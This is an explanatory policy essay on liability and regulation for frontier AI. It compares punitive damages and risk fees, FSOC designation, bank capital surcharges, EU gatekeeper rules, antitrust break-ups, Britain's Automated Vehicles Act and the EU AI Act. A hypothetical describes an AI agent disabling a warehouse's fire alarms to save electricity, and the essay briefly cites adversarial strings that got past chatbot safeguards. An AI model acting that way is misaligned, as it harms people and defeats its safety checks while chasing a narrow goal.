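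*Catastrophic Liability* suggests that a liability cap could persuade AI developers to accept safety certification voluntarily. The nuclear precedent offers only limited support for this, because American reactor owners need a licence anyway and cannot avoid safety regulation by giving up the cap. If certification were weak, developers would gain protection from lawsuits just by completing paperwork. The same article reports research finding that Japanese officials and companies followed formal procedures before the Fukushima accident while overlooking "uncomfortable knowledge".

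Neither insurance nor a pool can pay for a disaster that kills a large part of humanity, since there might be no working courts and nobody left to compensate. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes that courts award punitive damages after a smaller accident if it revealed that the developer had also risked an uninsurable one. The developer would owe these damages even without the malice or recklessness that they usually require.

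Suppose a warehouse tells an AI agent to save electricity, the agent switches off the fire alarms, and a fire causes $2 million of damage. The same tendency to pursue a goal regardless of the harm could be disastrous in a more powerful system. Suppose releasing the model carried a 10 per cent chance of a small accident like the fire and a one-in-100,000 chance of a $20 trillion catastrophe, which is an expected loss of $200 million. The court would award $2 billion in punitive damages for the fire. Before releasing the model, the developer would face a 10 per cent chance of paying that amount, so its expected cost would equal the $200 million of expected harm.

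The method depends on small accidents being fairly common. If the chance of a fire were only 1 per cent, the court would have to award $20 billion, and a developer with $5 billion would be judgment-proof again. Some dangerous models might also cause no small accidents before the large one. And because a single fire could cost the developer $2 billion, it would have a strong reason to settle quietly with the warehouse before anybody investigated the cause.

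American constitutional law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court warned that punitive damages of ten or more times the victim's compensation would rarely be valid. The award for the fire would be 1,000 times that compensation. Courts may consider harm that could have happened to the victim, but in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) the Court held that a jury may not punish a company directly for harm to people outside the lawsuit, who would include almost everyone the larger catastrophe threatened.

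In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Trout proposes that the government charge developers for risk in advance, through a mandatory fee for covering their liability. The government would set the fee by surveying experts, including the developers, and would use the money to support safety research. In the warehouse example, the fee would be $200 million, whether or not a fire happened. The fee avoids the constitutional difficulty because it is not a punishment.

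Both proposals require somebody to estimate the one-in-100,000 chance, and if the estimate is ten times too low, so is the charge. Experts can probably estimate it better than a jury, but they have no record of past catastrophes to work from. A fee also lets a developer that is confident enough in its model pay and release it anyway, whereas a licensing authority can refuse to allow the release.

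## Large banks and digital gatekeepers

A financial company can be dangerous because other firms depend on it, whereas regulators license a nuclear plant because of what could go wrong inside it. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, a money-market fund that had lent to it could not repay its investors in full. Investors rushed to withdraw from similar funds, and healthy companies that borrowed from those funds struggled to raise cash. Congress responded with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which lets regulators place a financial company under stricter supervision because its troubles could spread, even if it has done nothing wrong.

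The European Union applies a similar idea to the largest internet platforms, and American reformers once hoped to break up dominant manufacturers on the same basis. Frontier AI also has few suppliers and many users, so concentration might be a reason to regulate its developers too.

### Designation without misconduct

Dodd-Frank automatically subjects banks to stricter rules if their assets are large enough. Insurers and other lenders can be just as closely tied to the rest of the economy, so section 113 of the Act lets the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a committee of financial regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary, add them one at a time. According to the Council's notice in the Federal Register (2026), two-thirds of its voting members, including the Secretary, must agree that the company meets one of two tests.

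Under the distress test, the Council asks whether serious financial trouble at the company could threaten the country's financial stability. Under the activities test, it asks whether the company's size, scale, concentration, interconnections or mix of business could do so. Neither test requires misconduct. Congress also listed ten factors for the Council to weigh, such as the company's debt and its importance as a lender, but the company's record of obeying the law is not one of them.

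The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, then supervises the designated company. It sets rules on how much capital and ready cash the company must hold, how it manages risk, and how it would be wound up if it failed. The Council must reconsider each designation at least once a year. In 2013 and 2014 it designated GE Capital, the lending arm of the manufacturer General Electric, and the insurers AIG, Prudential and MetLife. None of them is still designated, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026).

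### MetLife goes to court

The Council voted nine to one to designate MetLife in December 2014, after a review in which the company supplied more than 21,000 pages. The one dissenter was the Council's insurance specialist. The majority relied on the distress test, reasoning that if MetLife got into serious trouble, firms that had lent to it would lose money, and MetLife might have to sell assets so fast that the price of similar assets fell. MetLife sued, and Judge Rosemary Collyer, in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016), set the designation aside as "arbitrary and capricious", which in American law means that the agency did not properly reason through its decision.

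Her main complaint was that the Council had ignored its own guidance. In 2012 it had announced that some of its criteria, including heavy borrowing, would measure how vulnerable a company was to distress. With MetLife, it used all the criteria to measure the damage that distress would do, and declined to consider how likely distress was. An agency may change its mind only if it admits the change and gives reasons for it, but the Council insisted that nothing had changed.

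The Council had also promised in its guidance to find a threat only if the harm would be severe enough to do significant damage to the broader economy. Collyer found that the Council had assumed damage on this scale without estimating it. For example, it noted that holders of $30.6 billion of one type of MetLife security "could sustain losses", but did not work out how much they would lose or how their losses would harm the markets. It also refused to subtract $48.7 billion for collateral, the assets that creditors could keep if MetLife did not pay. The Council replied that creditors would sell the collateral and push prices down elsewhere, but it did not estimate that effect either.

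The Council had also refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife, because Dodd-Frank did not expressly require it to. Collyer relied on *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), in which the Supreme Court held that an agency with power to regulate where "appropriate" could not ignore costs of about $9.6 billion a year. Dodd-Frank requires the Council to consider any risk-related factor it deems appropriate. The Council had never answered MetLife's argument that billions of dollars in new costs could make the company more likely to fail.

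Collyer held only that the Council had undertaken to estimate the likelihood of failure, not that Dodd-Frank itself requires such an estimate. She also remarked that measuring a company's connections without projecting losses would fit the activities test, which the Council had not used. The ruling therefore leaves open whether the Council could designate a company for its size and connections alone.

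The Constitutional Accountability Center (2017), a legal advocacy group, argued in an appeal brief that the Council had properly considered the effects of distress rather than its likelihood. The appeals court did not decide the question, because the government dropped the appeal after a new president took office.

The likelihood of failure matters if regulation is expensive, because the benefit of preventing a failure depends on how probable it was. But few people in 2006 thought AIG was likely to collapse, and two years later the government had to rescue it. If regulators must first show that a company is likely to fail, they will often act too late. A sensible compromise would be to ask regulators for only a rough range of probability, and to accept a lower probability where failure would do more damage. Bank regulators could base that range on past bank failures, but an AI regulator has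 no comparable record.

### GE Capital shrinks

GE Capital got its designation removed without a lawsuit. When the Council designated the company in 2013, GE Capital was financing about 57 million American consumers and 243,000 commercial customers, according to FSOC's *Basis for the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Rescission of Its Determination* (2016). The Council worried most about its short-term borrowing, which included $43 billion in commercial paper, a form of debt that investors can refuse to renew. Money-market funds held a large amount of this paper, and a default could have started a run like the one that followed Lehman's collapse.

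In April 2015 GE Capital announced changes explicitly aimed at losing its designation as systemically important, as the Bipartisan Policy Center recounts. It disposed of roughly $272 billion of assets and cut its short-term funding by 86 per cent, according to Mondaq's *FSOC Rescinds Systemically Important Designation of GE Capital*. It also stopped lending to American consumers and small businesses. The Financial Stability Oversight Council rescinded the designation in June 2016.

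Designation seems to have given General Electric a reason to do less of a risky activity, much as Shavell thought strict liability would. But the company had other reasons to shrink its lending arm, which investors had distrusted since the crisis. Goldman Sachs, another giant, also took over the remaining deposits of GE Capital's bank, so the risk to the whole system probably fell by less than GE Capital's accounts would suggest.

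### A charge that rises with size

Capital requirements for the largest banks rise in steps, whereas a company is either designated as a gatekeeper or not. Capital is shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, scores each bank on five equally weighted categories: its size, its connections with other financial firms, how hard its services would be to replace, its complexity and its cross-border business. A bank's score in each category is roughly its share of the total for a group of large banks worldwide, expressed in hundredths of a per cent.

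Consider an imaginary bank with these shares:

| Category | Share of the total | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 4% | 400 |
| Connections | 4% | 400 |
| Hard to replace | 5% | 500 |
| Complexity | 5% | 500 |
| Cross-border business | 2% | 200 |
| **Average** | **4%** | **400** |

Under the American rule of 2015, a bank that scores between 330 and 429 on this method must hold extra capital equal to 2 per cent of its assets, weighted by risk. If its weighted assets come to $1 trillion, it needs an extra $20 billion. If its average share rose to 4.5 per cent, its score would be 450 and the rate 2.5 per cent, so the requirement would be $25 billion on the same weighted assets. American banks must also calculate a second score, which includes short-term borrowing instead of how hard the bank is to replace, and meet whichever requirement is higher. The rates may change, because the banking agencies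 proposed new capital requirements for banks of all sizes in March 2026, according to PwC's *Our Take* (2026).

In *Calibrating the GSIB Surcharge* (2015), the Federal Reserve reasoned that if one bank's failure would do five times as much damage as another's, the first bank should hold enough capital to make its failure a fifth as likely, so that the expected damage is the same. The bank keeps the money and can lend it out, so the surcharge is not a fine, but it is still a burden because shareholders usually demand a higher return than lenders do.

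### The designation rules in 2026

The Council's guidance on designation has changed with the party in the White House. In March 2026 the Council voted unanimously to propose a return to the approach it adopted in 2019, during Donald Trump's first presidency. Under that approach, the Council would first look for risky activities across the market and ask existing regulators to deal with them, and would designate a company only if that did not work. It would also have to weigh costs against benefits and assess the likelihood of distress, which the 2023 guidance does not require.

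Regulating activities first is fairer to competitors. If the Council designates one insurer, its rivals can keep selling the same products without the extra costs. But a rule about a single product may miss the danger of one company selling a great many of them.

The proposal would also give a company under review an expected 180 days to deal with the problem before the Council began an in-depth review. This brings back something like fault, because most designated companies would have been warned and not done enough in response. British factory inspectors chose whom to prosecute in much the same way.

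Insurers and asset managers welcomed the proposal. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Shift on Nonbank Risks Hailed by Asset Managers, Insurers* (2026) reported that it would make designation "all but impossible". The practical change may be small, since the Council had already gone more than a decade without designating any nonbank, as American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation* notes. In July the Council was still working on the final text, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). On September 29 it approved a budget and minutes, but *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026) mentions no vote on the guidance, so the 2023 version appears to remain in force.

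### Europe's gatekeepers

The European Union's Digital Markets Act (2022) starts from numbers and leaves less to a committee's judgement. It covers "gatekeepers", companies that control a service, such as an app store or a search engine, through which other businesses reach their customers. The law presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets all of these conditions:

- It had a turnover in the EU of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one.
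- It provides the same service in at least three member states.
- In each of the last three financial years, the service had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.

A company that the European Commission designates as a gatekeeper has to follow a list of rules. For example, it may not rank its own products above its rivals' or combine personal data from different services without the user's consent. The Commission doesn't have to find fault to designate a company, but it can impose penalties only after a violation. It can fine a gatekeeper up to 10 per cent of the company's worldwide turnover, and can order a break-up only after repeated violations.

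A company can rebut the presumption by showing that its service is not an important gateway or that its position is not entrenched, but not by arguing that its size makes it more efficient. Apple's iMessage and Microsoft's search engine Bing both met the thresholds, but the Commission investigated and decided in 2024 not to designate them.

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, was less successful. In *ByteDance v Commission* (2024), it argued that its market value came mainly from China, that its European turnover was below the threshold, and that TikTok was a newcomer challenging Meta and Google. The EU's General Court dismissed the case, reasoning that ByteDance's high worldwide value and large European audience showed that it could make money from that audience. The court also found that TikTok, though perhaps a challenger in 2018, had grown within a few years to about half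 the size of Facebook and of Instagram, and that young people spent more time on it than on rival networks. ByteDance appealed to the EU's highest court.

The Commission had an easier task than the American council. FSOC had to explain how MetLife's distress would damage the economy, whereas the Commission could rely on numerical thresholds for users and financial size, and ByteDance then had to explain why those figures were misleading. The EU's rules for AI models contain a similar presumption based on computing power. Such thresholds make a law quicker to apply and more predictable, but they can miss important companies. In November 2025, the Commission opened investigations into whether to designate Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services even though they did not meet the thresholds.

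### Size alone is no offence

By contrast, the Supreme Court held in *United States v. United States Steel Corp.* (1920) that American antitrust law "does not make mere size an offense", although the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids a company to monopolize a market.

Judge Learned Hand came close to abandoning this rule in *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America* (1945), usually called *Alcoa*. The company made more than 90 per cent of the new aluminium ingot sold in the United States. Hand accepted that a company commits no offence if it gains a monopoly through skill or by accident. But he held Alcoa liable because it had kept adding capacity before rivals could enter the market, even though many people would call that good business.

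The Supreme Court set out the modern test for illegal monopolization in *United States v. Grinnell Corp.* (1966), a case about a company with 87 per cent of the market for centrally monitored alarms. The government must prove that a company has monopoly power and that it acquired or kept that power wilfully, not through "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident". A company that became dominant just by making the best AI model would therefore not be liable under this test.

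### Breaking up companies that did nothing wrong

Some lawyers and economists thought that this rule protected too many dominant companies. In 1968 a task force appointed by President Lyndon Johnson and led by the law professor Phil Neal proposed a Concentrated Industries Act. The Act would have applied to large industries in which four or fewer companies had at least 70 per cent of sales. A court could have made the leading companies shrink until none had more than 12 per cent of sales, without finding that any of them had misbehaved.

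Senator Philip Hart's Industrial Reorganization bill, which he introduced in 1972 and again in 1973, would have gone further. It presumed that a company had monopoly power if four or fewer companies made half the sales in its market, if its after-tax profits stayed above 15 per cent of its net worth for five years, or if it had faced no substantial price competition for three years. A special court could then have broken up the company, unless its power came solely from valid patents or a break-up would lose substantial economies of scale. A new commission would have drawn up plans for seven industries, including cars, steel, computers and energy.

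Neither proposal became law. A national antitrust commission set up by President Jimmy Carter considered the idea again in its 1979 report but stopped short of endorsing a statute.

Supporters argued that customers pay too much under a monopoly whether the company cheated or was merely lucky. Proving misconduct could also take many years. The government sued IBM in 1969 and dropped the case in 1982. Unlike a conviction, a break-up need not punish anyone, because shareholders can receive shares in the new companies. Robert Pitofsky also argued in *The Political Content of Antitrust* (1979) that concentrated economic power threatens democracy even if prices are low.

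Opponents replied that companies would compete less hard if they could be broken up for winning. Hand himself had warned against urging a company to compete and then turning on it when it won. In *Industry Structure, Market Rivalry, and Public Policy* (1973), the economist Harold Demsetz reasoned that if the leaders of concentrated industries were profitable because they kept prices high, their smaller rivals should have been unusually profitable too, since they sold at the same prices. He found that they were not, which suggested that the leaders had grown large because they were more efficient.

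Economists argued about this interpretation, but reformers could no longer claim that the profession agreed with them. Japanese companies were also taking customers from American carmakers and steelmakers, so breaking up the domestic giants came to look unnecessary and risky. Big business opposed the bills, and Hart, the bills' main champion in the Senate, died in 1976.

A government can order a break-up without finding wrongdoing. In 2009, after a market investigation, Britain's Competition Commission ordered BAA, which owned Heathrow, to sell Gatwick and Stansted. Airports are easy to separate because each has its own runways and customers. An AI developer may be harder to split because its main asset may be a single model. A court could order the developer to give its rivals a copy, but if the model was dangerous, more companies would then have it.

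### Which reasons carry over to AI

The best reason to treat AI developers like large banks is that many users depend on the same model. Insurers fear that one flaw in a popular model could hurt all its users at once, and ordinary software has failed this way. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights.

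Shared systems can do harm even when they work as designed. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that two employers who rank applicants with the same program can make worse hires overall than if each had used a less accurate method of its own. Both employers repeat the program's mistakes, so if one overlooks an applicant, the other is likely to as well.

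The argument is weaker if customers can easily switch. FSOC's proposed guidance, as Sullivan & Cromwell summarise it, treats concentration as a danger partly because other suppliers might not replace a lost service in time, at a similar price and volume. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might backstop the financing of AI infrastructure, though she soon qualified the remark. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, answered that there would be no bailout, because the country had at least five frontier companies and others would replace any that failed. That is a fair answer if a developer goes bankrupt, but it does not help if a model attacks its users' computers, because the damage will be done before anybody can switch.

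Sacks's promise might also be hard to keep if the armed forces or hospitals relied on the failing company. Designation could make a rescue more likely by leading lenders to believe that the government considers the company too important to lose. Dodd-Frank was meant to end such expectations, but a list of indispensable companies could encourage them.

Requiring extra capital, the usual remedy for banks, fits AI less well. Capital protects against insolvency, but a developer with another $20 billion of shareholders' money could still release a model that breaks into a hospital's computers. The developer would have more to lose in court, however, so a capital requirement that rose with the danger of its models could support a liability rule. But like the minimum asset requirements that Shavell criticised, it would shut out smaller companies.

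Political power is a serious concern too, but safety rules do little to limit it. A developer whose chatbot answers a large share of the public's questions could sway an election even if the chatbot never helped anybody build a weapon. Breaking the company up might reduce its influence while making AI less safe. Nine developers under the Neal Report's cap would each have less money to spend on safety and less to lose in a lawsuit, and might race each other harder. A regulator can also inspect five companies more thoroughly than fifty.

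More developers would not necessarily mean more variety either. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou and colleagues designed strings of text that got around the safeguards of small public models, and found that the same strings often worked on commercial chatbots from several companies. Those models are now old, but companies that train similar systems on similar data may still share weaknesses.

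Size is only a rough guide to danger. A chatbot with 45 million users may be fairly harmless, while a company with no customers may be testing a model that can attack a power grid. Company revenue, which some state AI laws use as a trigger, has the same weakness, though it is a better guide to which companies can afford to comply.

### Proposals to designate AI companies

FSOC cannot designate a typical frontier developer under section 113. The company would have to earn at least 85 per cent of its revenue from financial activities, or have at least 85 per cent of its assets related to them. FSOC may look for threats from outside finance, but where no financial regulator is responsible, it can do little more than recommend legislation to Congress.

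Its officials have lately worried more about banks using too little AI. In the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Concludes the Artificial Intelligence Innovation Series* (2026), Christina Skinner, the Treasury official responsible for the Council, warned that outdated regulation can make firms reluctant to innovate and that this reluctance can itself threaten financial stability.

Other proposals focus on the companies that supply technology to banks. In 2019 two members of Congress, Katie Porter and Nydia Velázquez, asked FSOC to consider designating the cloud services of Amazon, Microsoft and Google under a different part of Dodd-Frank, the one that covers the financial system's shared infrastructure. In November 2025 European supervisors used a law written for this purpose, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, to designate 19 technology suppliers as critical to the EU's financial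 firms, including the cloud businesses of the same three companies. Britain has a similar power, and in January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged the government to use it for major AI and cloud providers.

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, has instead addressed the banks that use AI. Its October 2026 guidance recommends that they define clearly when an AI agent must ask a person for approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. Such guidance may make a bank more careful with a model, but the bank cannot retrain a faulty one. Designating the supplier would reach the company that can. Neither approach would reach a developer whose dangerous model no bank used.

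By contrast, Anat Lior's *AI Strict Liability Vis-à-Vis AI Monopolization* (2020) defends strict liability for harm caused by AI and treats the dominance of a few technology giants as a reason for it. These companies can pay damages and spread the cost over millions of customers, so if they develop most AI, the common objection that strict liability would crush small innovators is much weaker.

This is convincing for the largest developers, but if small companies faced the same liability, some would leave the market and the largest would become more dominant. A legislature could avoid this by exempting smaller developers, as the ARCH Act does with its computing threshold. Lior's argument also depends more on wealth than on monopoly. A rich developer with twenty competitors could pay its victims as easily as a rich monopolist could, and a monopolist that had borrowed heavily to build its data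 centres might be unable to pay them.

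## Driverless cars in Britain

When a driverless car injures somebody in Britain, a 2018 law makes the car's insurer pay first, so the victim's compensation doesn't depend on whether the developer can afford it. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* deals with the other consequences of a crash, including who is responsible for the bad driving and whether anybody can go to prison. It moves responsibility from a driver to a company and mostly replaces prosecution with regulation.

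### From the driver to the company

The Act follows the recommendations of the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles* (2022). The two commissions, official bodies that advise on law reform, had spent four years on the subject. They concluded that a human driver could no longer be the main person accountable for road safety. People find it harder to monitor a task passively than to do it themselves, and they react poorly once their attention wanders. It would be unfair to convict someone for missing a red light after telling her she need not watch the road.

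Parliament could have applied the same driving offences to the company instead. The Law Commissions advised against this because they wanted a "no-blame safety culture" in which companies and regulators learn from mistakes. An engineer who expects a prosecution has good reason to tell investigators as little as possible. If he withholds what he knows about a software error, it may remain in every car of that model when a single update could have corrected them all.

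### Authorising a car

The Secretary of State for Transport can authorise a car, or a whole type of car, as self-driving if it can travel safely and legally without anyone controlling it or watching the road in case they need to step in. The authorisation specifies where and in what circumstances the car may drive itself. A car could count as self-driving on a dry motorway but not on a snowy village street. The authorisation also specifies whether somebody must sit ready to take over. If nobody has to, a licensed operator must oversee the journey.

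Every authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or the software developer, which is responsible for keeping it safe and legal while it remains authorised. The company must be competent, financially sound and of good repute. Its past conduct can therefore count against it, although authorisation is required regardless of fault.

Ministers must write safety principles designed to make authorised cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make the roads safer overall. Clinch and Chamberlayne point out in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport* that this is a higher standard than the average driver meets, since the average driver may be tired or distracted. It is also close to the standard courts use to decide whether a human driver was careless. But officials apply it to how the car drives, and need not decide whether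 the company was careless in building the car.

### When the car breaks the law

While the car drives itself, the person in the driving seat, whom the Act calls the "user-in-charge", generally commits no offence because of how it drives. She loses this immunity if the car signals her to take over and she has not done so by the end of the warning period, or if she tampers with the equipment to make the car drive itself where it is not authorised to. If she takes over after the car has turned the wrong way into a one-way street, she is not guilty as long as she then drives as carefully and competently as could be expected.

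The car itself can commit a "traffic infraction", which means doing something that would be an offence, or would attract a penalty charge, if a person had been driving. The regulator must assume that nobody can prove anything about this imaginary driver's state of mind. If the car runs a red light, the regulator therefore doesn't ask whether anybody at the company foresaw that it might.

After an infraction, the regulator has several options:

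- A compliance notice orders the company to take steps against similar infractions, such as updating its software.
- A redress notice orders it to make up for any loss, damage, inconvenience or even annoyance to other road users, which can include paying them.
- A monetary penalty notice imposes a fine, up to a maximum that ministers may link to the company's turnover.
- The regulator can also suspend, change or withdraw the car's authorisation. One infraction is sufficient grounds, and if the regulator merely suspects one, it can suspend the authorisation while it investigates.

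The sections on these notices contain no due-diligence defence, so a careful company may still have to pay, though it avoids a criminal conviction. A company also avoids a notice if the infraction was entirely the fault of a separate licensed operator. The Law Commissions expected officials to use their discretion. A human driver who stops in a box junction might get a £130 fine, but the Commissions wanted the regulator to find out why a driverless car had stopped there before choosing a sanction.

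Separate inspectors investigate why accidents happen. They can search premises, seize equipment and interview a witness before the police do, but establishing blame or liability is not part of their purpose under the Act. Their reports may include facts from which a reader could infer blame, but not the inspectors' opinions about it. The Act lets ministers decide whether lawyers may use these reports in court. That decision matters because engineers will be less frank if their answers can reappear in a lawsuit.

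### Punishing concealment

Because the regulator depends heavily on information from companies, the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* brings back criminal punishment for companies that give it false or misleading information relevant to safety, or fail to provide such information when required. The prosecutor need not prove intent, but the company can defend itself by proving due diligence. Destroying or altering the information is a separate offence that requires intent to keep the truth from the regulator. Individuals can go to prison for up to five years for any of these offences.

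The maximum sentence rises to 14 years if somebody dies or suffers serious injury. This applies only if the missing information pointed to a higher risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and an incident of that kind caused the death or injury. In an example from the Law Commissions, a company hides two tests, one with a cyclist and one with a pedestrian, which suggest that its sensors work badly at night. If the same problem makes a car hit a tree at night and kills the people inside, the company should face the aggravated charge, even though neither test involved a tree. It should not face that charge over a crash in daylight.

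A senior manager is guilty only if the prosecutor proves that she consented to the company's offence or connived in it. The rule is harsher for the "nominated individual", whom a company may have to put in charge of its safety information. If the company's information was false, this person is guilty unless she proves that she took all reasonable care, and the company's own defence does not help her. Under the wording of the Act, she could apparently also be guilty of the aggravated offence.

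The Law Commissions gave much the same reason as the Canadian judges, that she has information the prosecutor lacks. It is also fairer to demand an explanation from her than from an ordinary manager, because she must agree to take the role and checking the information is her job. Even so, it is troubling that she could go to prison for years for failing to prove that she was careful. A fine would be a more suitable maximum penalty unless the prosecutor proved that she knew the information was false or ignored an obvious risk that it was.

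### A cyclist in the rain

Suppose the Act is fully in force. On a wet night, a car is driving itself through Leeds, where it is authorised to do so, while the woman in the driving seat chats to a passenger. The car turns left across a cyclist's path and leaves him with a serious head injury.

Britain's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* makes insurers compensate people for harm that a car causes while driving itself, even if nobody was at fault. If the car injures a cyclist, its insurer pays him and can then try to recover the money from anyone else who was legally liable to him, such as the manufacturer. Recovering it may be slow and difficult, partly because it is unclear how Britain's product liability law of 1987 applies to new technology, but the cyclist does not have to wait. An insurer can afford to pay first because a single road accident, unlike a nuclear accident, costs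 it a manageable sum.

The Law Commissions found a gap in this protection. A fund run by motor insurers compensates people injured by ordinary uninsured cars, but it does not cover claims under the 2018 Act. The Commissions urged the government to provide for victims of uninsured self-driving cars.

The police would probably reach the scene first. Once the car's records showed that it had been driving itself, the regulator would decide whether the car had committed an infraction, and an inspector might separately investigate the cause. If reflections on the wet road had interfered with the sensors, the regulator could fine the company and ban all cars of that model from driving themselves in rain after dark until the company fixed the software. The woman in the driving seat would not be guilty of anything unless she had ignored a demand to take over or tampered with the car.

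Whether anybody else faced prosecution for concealment would depend on what the company had told the regulator before the crash:

| What the company had done | Likely result |
|---|---|
| It reported poor results from wet night tests, and the government authorised the car anyway | No offence of concealment |
| It never ran such tests | No offence, unless a rule required it to collect and report the results |
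| It left the results out by mistake, despite a proper system of checks | The company has a defence, but the nominated individual must prove her own care |
| It left them out and had no proper checks | The aggravated offence |
| It reported them fully but hid poor results about snow | The basic offence only |

If the cyclist had died, prosecutors could also have considered corporate manslaughter, a general offence that requires a gross breach of the company's duty of care.

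### Still waiting for the first authorisation

None of this can happen yet. Ministers may not authorise any car until both Houses of Parliament have approved the safety principles, and the government only began consulting on a draft in June 2026, according to The National Law Review's *UK Government Opens Consultation on Draft Safety Principles for Automated Vehicles*. A further consultation on the rest of the framework should follow around the turn of the year. Mondaq's *A Guide For Businesses Considering Self-driving Fleets* gives 2027 as the government's target for the full scheme.

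A few parts of the Act are already in force. Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force* records that since January 2026 the offence of tampering with a vehicle has covered its self-driving software. Most of the Act's permit scheme for driverless taxis and buses took effect in May, though Digital Policy Alert notes that the penalties for breaching a permit did not.

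London's first robotaxis have not used those permits. In September 2026, Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying passengers in fifteen cars, each with a safety driver (The Irish Times, *Driverless robotaxis try their luck on London's narrow streets*, 2026). *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that the cars run on ordinary private hire licences, which require a human driver. That driver remains legally responsible for the journey, so there is no evidence yet on whether the Act's approach makes cars safer.

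### Culprits, data and a vague standard

Some bereaved families will feel that the Act denies them justice. Britain has eight offences of causing death or serious injury by driving, and nobody commits them when a car drives itself. People who responded to the Law Commissions warned that the public wants to see dangerous drivers punished and may not accept a car that kills in the same way. Families get compensation without having to prove fault, and managers can go to prison if their company hid the danger. That is a good answer when nobody foresaw the crash, but it is less satisfying when the company disclosed a weakness and the government authorised the car anyway, since the officials who accepted the risk will probably face no penalty either.

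A more practical worry is that regulators and insurers depend on company data. Regulators need it to judge whether a car is safe, and insurers need it to find out whether the software or a person was driving. The Act lets officials demand documents, summon employees for interview and search premises with a warrant. It also lets ministers require police forces and councils to report incidents, which would help reveal accidents a company had kept quiet about. But the concealment offences cannot make a company report something it never measured, so ministers will also have to specify what it must test and record. Clinch and Chamberlayne complain that the draft safety principles do not address data collection. Ministers can still require it through separate regulations, which would be easier to enforce than a general principle.

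The same lawyers find parts of the draft too weak. It would require cars to be "considerate around" cyclists, children and other vulnerable people, which could mean almost anything. It contains ten principles of this kind and no numerical targets. The Law Commissions had wanted a measurable standard, and people who responded to them had proposed standards ranging from 5 to 75 per cent safer than human drivers.

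In *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, the technology industry's trade association, techUK, prefers principles based on behaviour but asks for more guidance on what they mean. A numerical safety standard would be hard to test before the cars are in wide use. Britain has about five road deaths per billion vehicle miles, so a company would have to drive some 600 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars were no more deadly. Officials therefore have little choice but to judge behaviour at first. Once thousands of cars are on the road, they should publish numerical comparisons with human drivers, including separate figures for cyclists and pedestrians.

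### Why AI models are harder to authorise

This scheme would be difficult to copy for general-purpose AI models. A car has one task, and its authorisation can list the roads and weather in which it may drive itself. The same AI model can write a wedding speech and search a bank's software for flaws, and its customers will find uses that nobody considered before its release. Officials also know how often human drivers crash, but they have no similar figures for how often a careful human adviser gives a dangerous answer. Some of a model's tasks, such as searching thousands of programs for flaws overnight, have no human equivalent to compare it with.

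The concept of a traffic infraction would also be hard to apply to AI models. It resembles one of Ramakrishnan's tests for a malfunction, which is whether a model did something that would be a crime if a person did it. For cars, the regulator can ignore state of mind because most traffic offences do not depend on it. But fraud requires dishonesty, and in English law the basic hacking offence requires the hacker to know he has no permission. If a regulator had to assume that nobody could prove anything about state of mind, a model that tricked a pensioner out of her savings would have committed no infraction. A legislature would have to define the forbidden results itself, such as unauthorised entry to a computer.

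Learning from accidents also works best when they are frequent and small. A fleet of cars will have many minor collisions before most of its serious ones, whereas an AI model's first serious accident could be a catastrophe.

The concealment offences would be much easier to adapt. A court would not need a human benchmark or a list of permitted uses to decide whether a developer had hidden a test result that would have changed a reasonable person's view of the model's safety. Lawsuits already give developers reasons not to look too closely at what their models can do, and the offences would add to those reasons unless the legislature also required the tests.

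## The European Union's rules for AI models

The European Union's AI Act does not require companies to get permission before releasing a general-purpose AI model, whereas Britain requires official authorisation for self-driving cars. The Act instead places extra duties on the providers of the most powerful models, meaning the companies that develop them and put them on the market. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties. A separate law, the new Product Liability Directive, sets out when people can claim compensation for harm caused by defective software.

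The AI Act's strictest rules can apply to a provider that has done nothing wrong, but the Commission can fine the provider only if it broke those rules intentionally or negligently. The directive lets some injured people claim compensation without proving negligence, but excludes many others.

### Which models pose systemic risk

The AI Act imposes the extra duties on models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and can spread through the many products built on them. According to the definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, the risk must also significantly affect the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to things such as health, security or fundamental rights.

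The European Commission's *Article 51*, an online copy of the Act's text as amended up to July 2026, gives two ways for a model to enter this category. The model may have "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes if training it used more than 10^25 operations in total. Or the Commission may decide, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact.

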